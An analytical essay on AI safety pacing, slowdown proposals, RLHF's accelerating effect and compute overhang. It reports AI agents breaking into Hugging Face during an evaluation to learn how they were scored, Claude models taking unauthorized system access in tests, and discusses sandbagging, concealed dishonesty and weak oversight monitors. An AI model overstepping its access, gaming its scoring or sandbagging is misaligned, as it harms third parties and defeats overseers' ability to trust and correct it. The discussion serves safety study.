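Those who expect safety research to keep up often say that, until recently, it had nothing suitable to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time if the 2023 calls for a pause had succeeded. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go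 wrong. Amodei believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even a year or two before models became critically dangerous, and they spent that time on alignment. The essay proposes a plan for slowing the whole industry.

Amodei's main example of what can go wrong is from July 2026, when AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. Nobody had asked them to do this, and according to Amodei some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

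Researchers probably could not have studied this behavior in 2023, because it depended on large numbers of agents that could plan, communicate and keep working toward a shared goal, and the models of the time could do little of that. The incident also corrected the belief that most current models were well aligned. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most existing language models "pretty well aligned" and worried mainly about their successors. The models that attacked Hugging Face came from another company, but the attack happened only eight months after his assessment.

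The same incident shows a drawback of waiting for more advanced models to study, since those models can do real damage while people study them. Amodei fears that in six to 12 months a swarm of agents, no worse aligned but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There is therefore a period when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them but still weak enough for people to survive their failures. The argument for slowing down now is that this period has begun and could be short.

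Amodei's dismissal of a pause in 2023 is convincing for experiments but less so for theory. If alignment does depend on long chains of insight, an extra year in 2023 would have given researchers more time to work through them, however capable the models were. A pause would also have given governments time to prepare, which Amodei counts among the benefits of slowing down today. The same reasoning could let a developer call every pause premature, since researchers will probably learn more about dangerous AI from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026. At some point the danger must outweigh what researchers can learn, and Amodei's judgment that this point has come depends on a forecast about the next year.

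A year or two may not be enough. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. This estimate takes into account the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, though Lifland finds those plans vague. Both sides agree that time would be valuable now, but they differ over how much work remains and over how much each month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

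Having good examples of a problem to study also doesn't guarantee that researchers can fix it quickly. Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in the documents it publishes about its models, but evidently had not yet managed to eliminate them.

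### Handing safety research to AI

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how much AI can add to safety work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first examined about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a task, and relied on AI agents to search them because there were so many. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and one of the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

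Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to read them. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A company could not have done this without AI. But finding four known incidents is weak evidence that the search would catch a kind nobody had thought of, and Claude was reviewing models from its own family.

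Searching transcripts suits AI unusually well because the work can be done in parallel and the reviewer knows roughly what to look for. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety as a whole may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure. An AI trying to improve a model's programming can run the model's programs, see how many work, discard the ideas that fail and try thousands more. If it tries to make a model more honest, a model that has learned to hide its dishonesty may get the same score as one that has become honest, so thousands of further attempts could select for better concealment.

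The difference also affects how to read the evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic applies to well-defined tasks, so safety research may not have doubled its pace too. Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI raises productivity less on safety teams than on other teams, and they urge companies to collect it. Companies could give AI systems both safety and capability research tasks and compare the results, or ask staff in both areas how much time AI saves them.

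Some parts of safety research have clear measures, such as how often a model resists attempts to make it break its rules, or how many deliberately planted faults a monitoring system catches. AI should speed up this work about as much as it speeds up ordinary programming. Safety research will probably advance quickly on problems people know how to test for, and much more slowly on models that behave well only when they expect a test.

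People also have to oversee the AI agents that do research. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap because it frees researchers from routine work, AI agents leave detailed records, and a company can monitor an agent continuously, which no human employee would accept. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work for people to check, and people who no longer write the code themselves may stop understanding it well enough to notice mistakes. OpenAI's agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers do, so even researchers who did nothing but check would each have about three days of work to check every day. Researchers may also spend the time they save on building stronger models instead of on oversight.

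All of this could happen with an aligned AI. If the AI is misaligned, a developer might be asking an untrustworthy model to certify its own successor. The model could overlook faults that it shares with the successor, or deliberately do slightly worse safety research than it can. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and it is hard to catch because it can look like honest failure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers from its own models, treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat but considers the company's precautions likely to limit the harm. The report also includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. Claude's approval is poor evidence that Claude is safe, though its review can still expose weak arguments.

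Developers can check a model's work by hiding known faults in a system to see whether the model reports them, using an older and better-understood model to watch a newer one, or having people verify the steps of an argument that only an AI could have found. These methods make AI useful for safety research well before anyone can prove that it is aligned. They work least well where the known faults differ from the unknown ones. Extra reviewers also don't help much if they are copies of the same model. Trammell notes that such copies have strongly correlated biases, so a thousand of them may miss the same thing.

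The case for AI-assisted safety research is strongest while models are helpful but too weak to deceive a careful team. How long this period lasts depends on how fast capabilities improve. If models take only a few months to go from useful assistants to better researchers than any human, developers will have little time to learn which of their methods they can trust.

### How well can anyone measure safety?

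Rising scores on safety tests don't necessarily show that safety research is keeping up, because the tests may largely measure general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined language models' results on general tests into a single capability score and compared it with the models' scores on common safety benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore raise its safety scores by training a more capable model, and report progress on safety without having done any safety research.

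The models in that study are long out of date, but the problem it identified remains. A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can't show alignment falling behind, because its scores improve fastest when capability grows fastest. Such a correlation isn't always bad news. If more capable models really do make fewer false statements, faster progress will bring that improvement sooner, without a special research program.

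Some tests catch problems that greater capability doesn't remove. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. A newer model is therefore not automatically better aligned, and a company facing fierce competition can still hold one back.

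OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its researchers may have fixed the underlying problem within weeks, which would be an impressive example of safety work keeping up, or the later model may have passed the tests while keeping some of the same tendencies. It is hard to know which because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and scores on companies' alignment benchmarks may partly reflect training that taught models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents, but without good measurements it is difficult to say how much this helped.

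Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Three METR researchers assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that it was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because alignment training or safeguards would have stopped them. They described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

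This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Good alignment could keep a model safe through a large gain in capability, but safety that depends on a model's limitations shrinks with every gain, and faster development makes it shrink faster. If METR is right about why the risk was low in July, the low rating gives Anthropic little reassurance about the next model it builds.

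*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic's earlier assessment put the misalignment risk at "very low", a rating that has since changed. It adds that models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests can no longer measure further improvement. Anthropic also found that a filter meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for 11 months. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of task that models can complete would grow about eightfold in 11 months. An oversight that is minor with the models at the start of such a period could be serious with those at the end.

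Speed also influences which research people attempt. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. In Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 3, 2026, the team announced that it will put less effort into fully explaining how networks work and more into safety research that can be useful within 18 months. Explaining networks completely has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going well. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

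The choice is sensible for a team that expects very powerful models soon. A project that needs ten years is of little use if superintelligence arrives in three, while a monitor that catches half of all serious misbehavior would be useful immediately. But fully understanding a network may take a long chain of insights. If practical monitors don't work on superintelligent systems, researchers will need that understanding and will have started working toward it later.

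## Do safety work and public warnings speed up AI development?

Some people who fear advanced AI think their own field has brought it closer. They point to methods that turned hard-to-control models into products, companies founded by worried people, and warnings that taught investors and governments how powerful AI might become. All of these have probably sped up development somewhat. The amount matters because speeding it up by a week is a small drawback compared with a real advance in safety, but two years would be an enormous one.

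### Training from human feedback

The most debated method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the language model to write answers that the second model rates highly. This lets people teach the model qualities, such as tact, that nobody can write down as a rule.

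Paul Christiano began writing about training AI on human judgments in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017 to develop the idea. He saw it as a first step toward supervising AI whose work people can't judge unaided. Most researchers he spoke to thought human judgments were too expensive for the method to be practical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong once it worked. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead of simulated feedback. Geoffrey Irving began a larger project on language models in 2018, and colleagues later prepared the method for use in products.

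OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. According to Reuters, UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and the bank's analysts could not recall a faster-growing consumer internet app. Some people in AI safety concluded that alignment research had helped start a commercial race. Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and in the comments he and his critics tried to estimate how much harm the work had done.

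He mainly argued that a field makes progress by solving real problems one at a time. Researchers have to build RLHF before they can learn how it fails, and more ambitious methods use many of the same parts. He also doubted that RLHF had sped up AI much, because he thought other training methods worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable. He compared holding back RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

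Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. Among other leading laboratories, only Anthropic had built its own RLHF system, and many of the same people worked there. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT's success led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT caught on because OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users and made it easy to try, when few people had noticed how good the models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

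Neither Christiano nor Habryka had a clean comparison of models with and without RLHF. OpenAI had used RLHF on one version of GPT-3.5 and a simpler method on the version before it, and Christiano saw only modest gains. But the later version may also have had better training data, and scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when users try to make it misbehave. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that turned hostile toward users in February 2023. Relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, he took its failure as evidence that RLHF makes the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another participant replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF.

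Habryka and Christiano were closer on the total effect than they first seemed. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano found believable. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go disproportionately to general AI and thought ChatGPT might have set off a race. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which comes to one or two months. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI, including his work on early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

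These are guesses, and Christiano called his a wild one, but they show roughly what the benefits have to outweigh. If RLHF advanced alignment research by more than two months, it left the world better prepared even on Habryka's figures. If it advanced that research by only a week, it was a mistake on Habryka's figures but may not have been on Christiano's.

The claim that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway is a weaker defense of Christiano's work than it seems. A critic pointed out that, if so, his work can't have done much good either. Christiano answered that most science has its effect by making things happen sooner. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well. He also conceded that the methods he had hoped to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Alignment researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and worked on something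 else in the meantime.

Nielsen argued more broadly in 2025 that alignment keeps increasingly powerful models acceptable to customers, governments and the press, which makes them more attractive as products and brings superintelligence closer. The market pays for this kind of safety but not for protection against what people could do with such systems, and the protection built into a model is easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

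Nielsen gives no estimate of the speed-up, but his argument holds even if RLHF wasn't decisive, since a long series of methods that each saved a few weeks would add up. Recent events support his view that alignment sells. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, so a better alignment method might have brought a stronger model to market sooner. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that trust and alignment were becoming the abilities that most distinguish agents from one another, and that any laboratory that neglected them would fall behind. His remark appears in 张 (2026), *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天，科技巨头们是来真的吗？*, a Chinese news report on that month's dispute.

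If Zuckerberg is right, though, companies would pay for alignment even if nobody feared extinction. In that case, researchers who join them out of fear add less to the speed of development than Nielsen thinks, and also less to safety. Nielsen's conclusion also depends on his belief that the power of AI is the fundamental danger, whoever controls it. Someone who worries mainly about AI that nobody controls will accept more acceleration in exchange for better control. And Nielsen admits that governance might catch up. People in 5000 BCE would have predicted ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, but institutions improved.

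He suggests that safety researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or strengthens governance and defenses elsewhere. By that test, research on screening orders for synthetic DNA looks better than research on making chatbots follow instructions. The test is less helpful for work such as detecting models that deliberately underperform, which makes a company's products safer but might also give outsiders grounds to stop a release.

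### Companies founded for safety

Christiano thought the strongest argument that safety-minded people did harm was that they had helped to train language models at all, rather than that they had worked on RLHF. Some of these people also started companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and people who left it later founded Anthropic. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to NDTV's *The Big Short investor has this to say on SpaceX*. 张 reports that Anthropic agreed to compute deals worth $517 billion in 11 months.

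In November, Amodei explained the reasoning behind the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company raises standards throughout the industry. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its practices also attract talented people, which pushes rivals to adopt the same practices. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

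The leading company has the most influence of this kind, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling that tension but has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks its record vindicates the strategy.

Amodei has the most reason to deny that Anthropic sped up AI development, so his admission settles that it did, but he doesn't estimate by how much. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests the effect is not trivial. But without Anthropic, many of its researchers and investors would have been at other AI companies. Its effect on the pace is the difference between what they did at Anthropic and what they would have done elsewhere. Its contribution to safety has to be measured the same way, so Amodei's claim that the company lowers the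 total risk depends on a comparison nobody can observe.

The technical foundations of language models came mostly from outside safety work. Christiano notes that mainstream language researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design on which today's models build. Alec Radford of OpenAI then had the idea of training transformers on large amounts of text before giving them a task, which Christiano says had nothing to do with alignment. Safety-minded people later helped turn these ideas into products, and the acceleration they caused probably came from that work.

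A large lead for a safety-minded AI company may mostly speed up its rivals, because AI companies learn from one another's products, papers and former employees. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) makes a similar argument about weapons. If a country already has far better weapons than its enemies, and its secrets leak faster the further ahead it gets, more research won't lengthen its lead for long and will hurry both sides toward more destructive weapons. Bostrom concluded that such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. Amodei says the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the case for trying to be first.

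There is some evidence that standards spread. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to its employees', and Amodei reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Zuckerberg also said that a larger and more varied group of evaluators would help. But these are statements of support, and the July attack on Hugging Face gave every company a reason to make them regardless of what Anthropic did.

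### Publicity as a hazard

In his paper, Bostrom also named the fear that talking about a danger can increase it. He called a risk that comes from spreading true information an information hazard. The harm can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to something powerful increases the risk, even if the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a public debate about defending against engineered viruses draws their attention to one of them.

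Attention to AI can do damage even when nobody means any harm. It is enough for an investor to notice what language models can do and pay for a larger one. If Christiano is right, ChatGPT is a nearly pure example of attention having this effect, because the underlying ability had existed for some time and the release mainly corrected what people believed. He thought OpenAI's critics could reasonably call the release a very destructive decision, but he also thought people would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out, less than four months later. On that view, the publicity brought the rush forward by a few months at most.

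ChatGPT's growth in users is well documented, as are the chatbots that Microsoft and Google released within months. The timing fits Habryka's claim that ChatGPT set off an arms race between the two companies. But his $10 billion figure is conjecture, and both companies had already been spending heavily on AI for years.

ChatGPT was also a product, which makes it poor evidence about warnings. A remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is better evidence. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in general AI, helping the AI laboratory DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may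 have enjoyed saying this about a fierce critic, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe. But he helped make the decision to start OpenAI, so his claim about Yudkowsky's part in it is worth taking seriously.

A warning that AI may be powerful enough to end civilization also implies that it may be powerful enough to win a war. A government that focuses only on the military potential has a reason to speed up AI development. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of an actual race. They worried that both could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation.

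*Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that a country has less to fear from falling behind in AI than from the belief that there is a race, because that belief pushes everyone to deploy unsafe systems. By the time it was published, Vladimir Putin had declared that the leader in AI would rule the world, and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI programs.

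Neither work measures how much the rhetoric changed what anyone did. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's plans for leadership and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers. If governments were already competing, talk of a race may have been mostly a result of that competition. Still, the two messages are easily mixed. In his November essay, Amodei calls for slowing down but also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

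Keeping quiet also has dangers. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often advertise it, as when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban the dull memoir *Spycatcher* and made it a bestseller. He thought it possible that studying existential risk could do more harm than good, but expected it to help on balance. The risk of drawing attention to general AI was also larger when few people took it seriously. A warning in 2010 could introduce an investor to the idea, but an investor today has probably used a chatbot and seen the size of the compute deals, so another warning can't add much.

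### Should researchers publish what models can do?

The problem is more acute for measurements of AI's abilities, because they show companies where to improve. In a second essay from 2023, Christiano argued for publishing them anyway. He wrote it at the request of an evaluation group he had helped set up, which later became METR.

Christiano gave several reasons why a better understanding of AI would reduce the risk. Developers who underestimate a model won't protect it well against theft. Governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do, so they will act late if they don't see its abilities early. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly assumes, for instance, that its model can't tell a test from real use. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that sharing such information does five to ten times as much good as the resulting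 acceleration does harm.

He thought the acceleration would be small, because the people pushing AI forward fastest already know what their models can do, and published results mostly inform everyone else. Different people also tend to come up with the same good ideas at about the same time. Within two months of GPT-3's release, people had independently discovered more than once that it did better when it reasoned step by step. He also expected slower progress later to make up for part of any speed-up.

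One prediction in the essay now looks wrong. Christiano was fairly relaxed about progress on AI agents because he expected them to work in steps that people could follow. He thought agents might become as useful as humans before they showed any serious reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. Habryka answered that companies would probably train agents directly on results, which would make them much harder to check. Developers did adopt reinforcement learning on a large scale, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. However, Christiano had said that the case for sharing information didn't depend on this prediction, and the attack arguably strengthens that case, since outsiders learned the agents' motive from METR's published investigation.

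Later in 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, wanted to pay for better measurements of what language-model systems can do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were greater. She asked other safety researchers for their views, as she was wary of the unilateralist's curse: if many people can each take a risky step alone, the step tends to happen as soon as the most optimistic of them approves, even if most of the others think it's a mistake.

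Cotra therefore surveyed 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaning positive about the plan, four had no idea, one was leaning negative and nobody was outright negative. Their instinctive reactions were more mixed, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply were opposed, a majority (25 of 47, or 53%) would still have been in favor. But Cotra chose whom to ask, the answers weren't anonymous, and her message began by saying that she wanted to launch the program. As a commenter pointed out, she also had a great deal of influence over funding in the field, and researchers may hesitate to tell a funder that her plan is harmful. The survey also shows only what people in the field believed, and they might have been wrong.

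Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered "no idea". He doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do once measurements showed that a model was dangerous. He thought developers might train away the warning signs and carry on, and that tests that missed the real problems would give a false sense of security. He would rather have seen effort go into hard limits on capabilities. Habryka was torn but leaned positive, and his view depended on what the money funded. He thought a $5 million project to train a leading model in many game environments would be bad, while smaller projects that adapted existing models for less than about $1 million were probably good. He was more confident that people should speak openly about existential risk.

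Events so far partly support both views. Through measurements and investigations, people outside the companies have learned facts they could not have found themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they slowed some training after the summer's incidents. That is roughly what Christiano hoped for. But neither company had agreed in advance what result would make it stop, which was Soares's complaint. It is unknown whether METR's charts also drew in investors.

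### Restraint or hype?

A warning from an AI company is harder to interpret than one from a researcher, because the company sells what it warns about. Amodei published his first call to slow down on September 12, 2026. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. Two days later Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before it collapsed, called this talk self-serving.

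张 reports Burry's view that language models are not AI and will never become general AI, so there is nothing to slow down. Burry also argued that competitors are catching up and that a slowdown would favor the companies already in front. He said a company about to go public needs hype, and creates it by boasting that its product may be too powerful to be safe. He added that talk of slowing down for safety gives companies an excuse for growth that is slowing anyway, now that their share listings seem delayed.

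The claim about language models is the weakest, because a model that can break into another company's computers is dangerous whatever Burry calls it. The claim about competitors is more serious, because a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's position, and a company can want such a rule for both good and bad reasons. The remaining two claims, that companies use fear to sell shares and that they use it to explain why they aren't selling any, are in tension but could be true of different companies. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026, partly for safety reasons, while sources told reporters that Anthropic still might.

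Burry also has a financial stake, though as with Huang, that doesn't make him wrong. *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his bet against AI stocks. By October 2026, he was openly hoping for a crash that would stop both listings, according to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026).

Marketing can't explain where the warnings came from. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence in 2002, and Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Nielsen adds that many worried people have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI. But a sincere warning can still work as advertising. Grba (2026), a scholar of art and technology, argues that speculation about superintelligence influences research, drives industry practice and feeds corporate rhetoric. It could have all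 these effects even if everyone who speculates is honest. It is hard to establish how much money such talk has attracted, because Anthropic's models were also getting much better while its valuation rose.

Apart from any effect on speed, warnings may draw governments' attention away from present harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for setting up task forces for hypothetical future systems while the laws that protect workers and limit surveillance fall behind. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false, and some of the proposed remedies, such as independent testing, would help with present harms too.

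The September warnings produced some restraint and also a backlash. President Trump told Jensen Huang in a phone call on September 14 that fears of AI taking over were a hoax, and Huang agreed. Huang later said that companies should run as fast as they can and pause if they find that they are losing control or that their products are unsafe. Altman, who had backed Amodei, said that a company's commitment to safety should not depend on what others do. This does not look like a simple sales campaign, which would be unlikely to lead the president to deny the product's most striking capability.

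A company's spending is an unreliable test of whether its warnings are sincere. Anthropic's $517 billion of compute deals seem inconsistent with a call to slow down. But buying less would save the company money, and 张 cites a report by the news site Axios that some observers see this as a reason for Anthropic to want a slower pace. Either sincere concern or self-interest could lead the company to buy more compute or less.

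## Could faster progress now make the later stages safer?

Some people who take the risk of misaligned superintelligence seriously still want AI to advance quickly now. They think this could prevent a more sudden jump in capabilities later, expose faults while systems are too weak to do much harm, or lead sooner to an AI that could end other threats to humanity. If they are right, a slowdown could raise the total risk even though it gives alignment researchers more time.

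### Overhang

An overhang is unused potential that could make later progress sudden. Suppose governments forbid developers to train larger models for five years, while factories keep making better chips. When the ban ends, a developer can add five years' worth of computing power in a single step. Its next model may be far more capable than its last, and researchers will have had no chance to study the models in between.

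In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest path was for general AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He thought an early arrival would leave less spare compute for a sudden jump and might make coordination easier.

An overhang could make a pause harmful, or just less useful than it looks. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* says that people who raise the subject often don't make clear which they mean. Gan's model estimates the chance of a catastrophe during the takeoff period. In its main scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a developer that pauses for a year returns to four times as much compute, which the model assumes doubles the speed of research. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period then delays the final system by only 5.2 months. The developer makes up more than half of the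 lost time, but the pause still gains some time.

The outcome depends heavily on the rule in force when development resumes. If the developer can again use half its compute for capability research, it catches up as described. If a regulator holds it to its old pace, capability research needs only an eighth of the larger compute supply, and the rest can go to safety research or to customers. The table shows the results in Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measured data.

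| | Chance of catastrophe during takeoff |
|---|---|
| Full speed, no pause | 75% |
| Early 12-month pause, safety research achieves nothing, faster restart | 70% |
| Early 12-month pause with more safety research, faster restart | 20% |
| Early 12-month pause with more safety research, restart at the old pace | 15% |

The last two pauses start six weeks apart, which may explain part of the difference in their results. The pause in the second row helps a little because the developer later spends less time with each of the most dangerous models. This works only early on, because after month 12.8 of an 18-month takeoff the model already running is dangerous, and a pause that produces no safety knowledge raises the risk.

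The model's results for a faster restart assume that each gain in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it comes, which people who fear an overhang would reject. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if haste makes each gain more dangerous, so the model can't show that a sudden restart is safe. It does show that a regulator could prevent one, provided the rules last beyond the pause. The AI Futures Project warns about the case where they don't, in which compute left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

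Grace criticizes the habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited, so that a temporary delay counts as no delay at all. People make that mistake when they reject a pause simply because developers would catch up afterwards. Grace's list of ways to slow AI also includes reducing the supply of compute, which would shrink an overhang. The overhang is worst when a government restricts training but lets chips accumulate.

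Faster development also doesn't guarantee smooth progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts that a moratorium on large training runs would create a compute overhang, but notes that a breakthrough in computing or a sudden increase in funding could also cause an abrupt rise in compute. It acknowledges that longer timelines might improve safety more than a smoother takeoff would.

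*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how AI capabilities could jump even if AI already used most of the world's computers. One of those AIs might find better algorithms or chip designs that let the same electricity run thousands of faster systems. There is plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data center uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. When a training run ends, the developer can also use the same chips to run many copies of the new model.

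The page also points out that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, and concludes that his argument was an excuse. His motives don't affect whether the argument was sound, but the added hardware does weaken it, because an early start reduces the danger of an overhang only if compute is scarce, and Altman has helped to make it plentiful.

### Can stored compute replace missed research?

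How much a developer could catch up depends on what was holding it back. If it was short of chips, a stockpile would help a great deal. If it needed experimental results, it would still have to run the experiments, some of them in sequence.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that chips account for only part of AI progress, since METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI assistance with research rather than more compute. A pause that stopped this research would stop much of what drives progress, and chips bought in the meantime would not supply the missing results. But METR studied a company working at full speed, so its estimate is weak evidence of how quickly a company would recover from a pause. Gan's figure of 5.2 months depends on an assumption about how much compute speeds up research. If research depends less on compute than Gan assumes, the developer would catch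 up more slowly.

A narrow pause that forbids only the largest training runs would still let researchers test better methods on small models. Ideas and chips would accumulate, and the first large run after the pause would benefit from both. A broader pause that also stopped those experiments would leave less of an overhang, but it would be harder to enforce and would cost more.

In 2023, Paul Christiano applied the overhang argument to know-how. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models, but he suspected they were spending far less on turning them into agents. If agents mattered, the neglected improvements were "dry tinder" that would allow rapid progress once companies invested in them. Making the easy improvements early would leave fewer for later.

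He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, though he thought anything from zero to 0.9 of a day was reasonable. He also guessed that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. If r is the time recovered later for each day lost now, and v is the value of a later day compared with one now, the exchange pays when

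r × v > 1

Christiano's guesses give 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is break-even. Recovering 0.9 of a day would give 1.8, and recovering 0.2 would give 0.4. He concluded that speeding up agents was roughly neutral and perhaps good, but he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it for the sake of safety.

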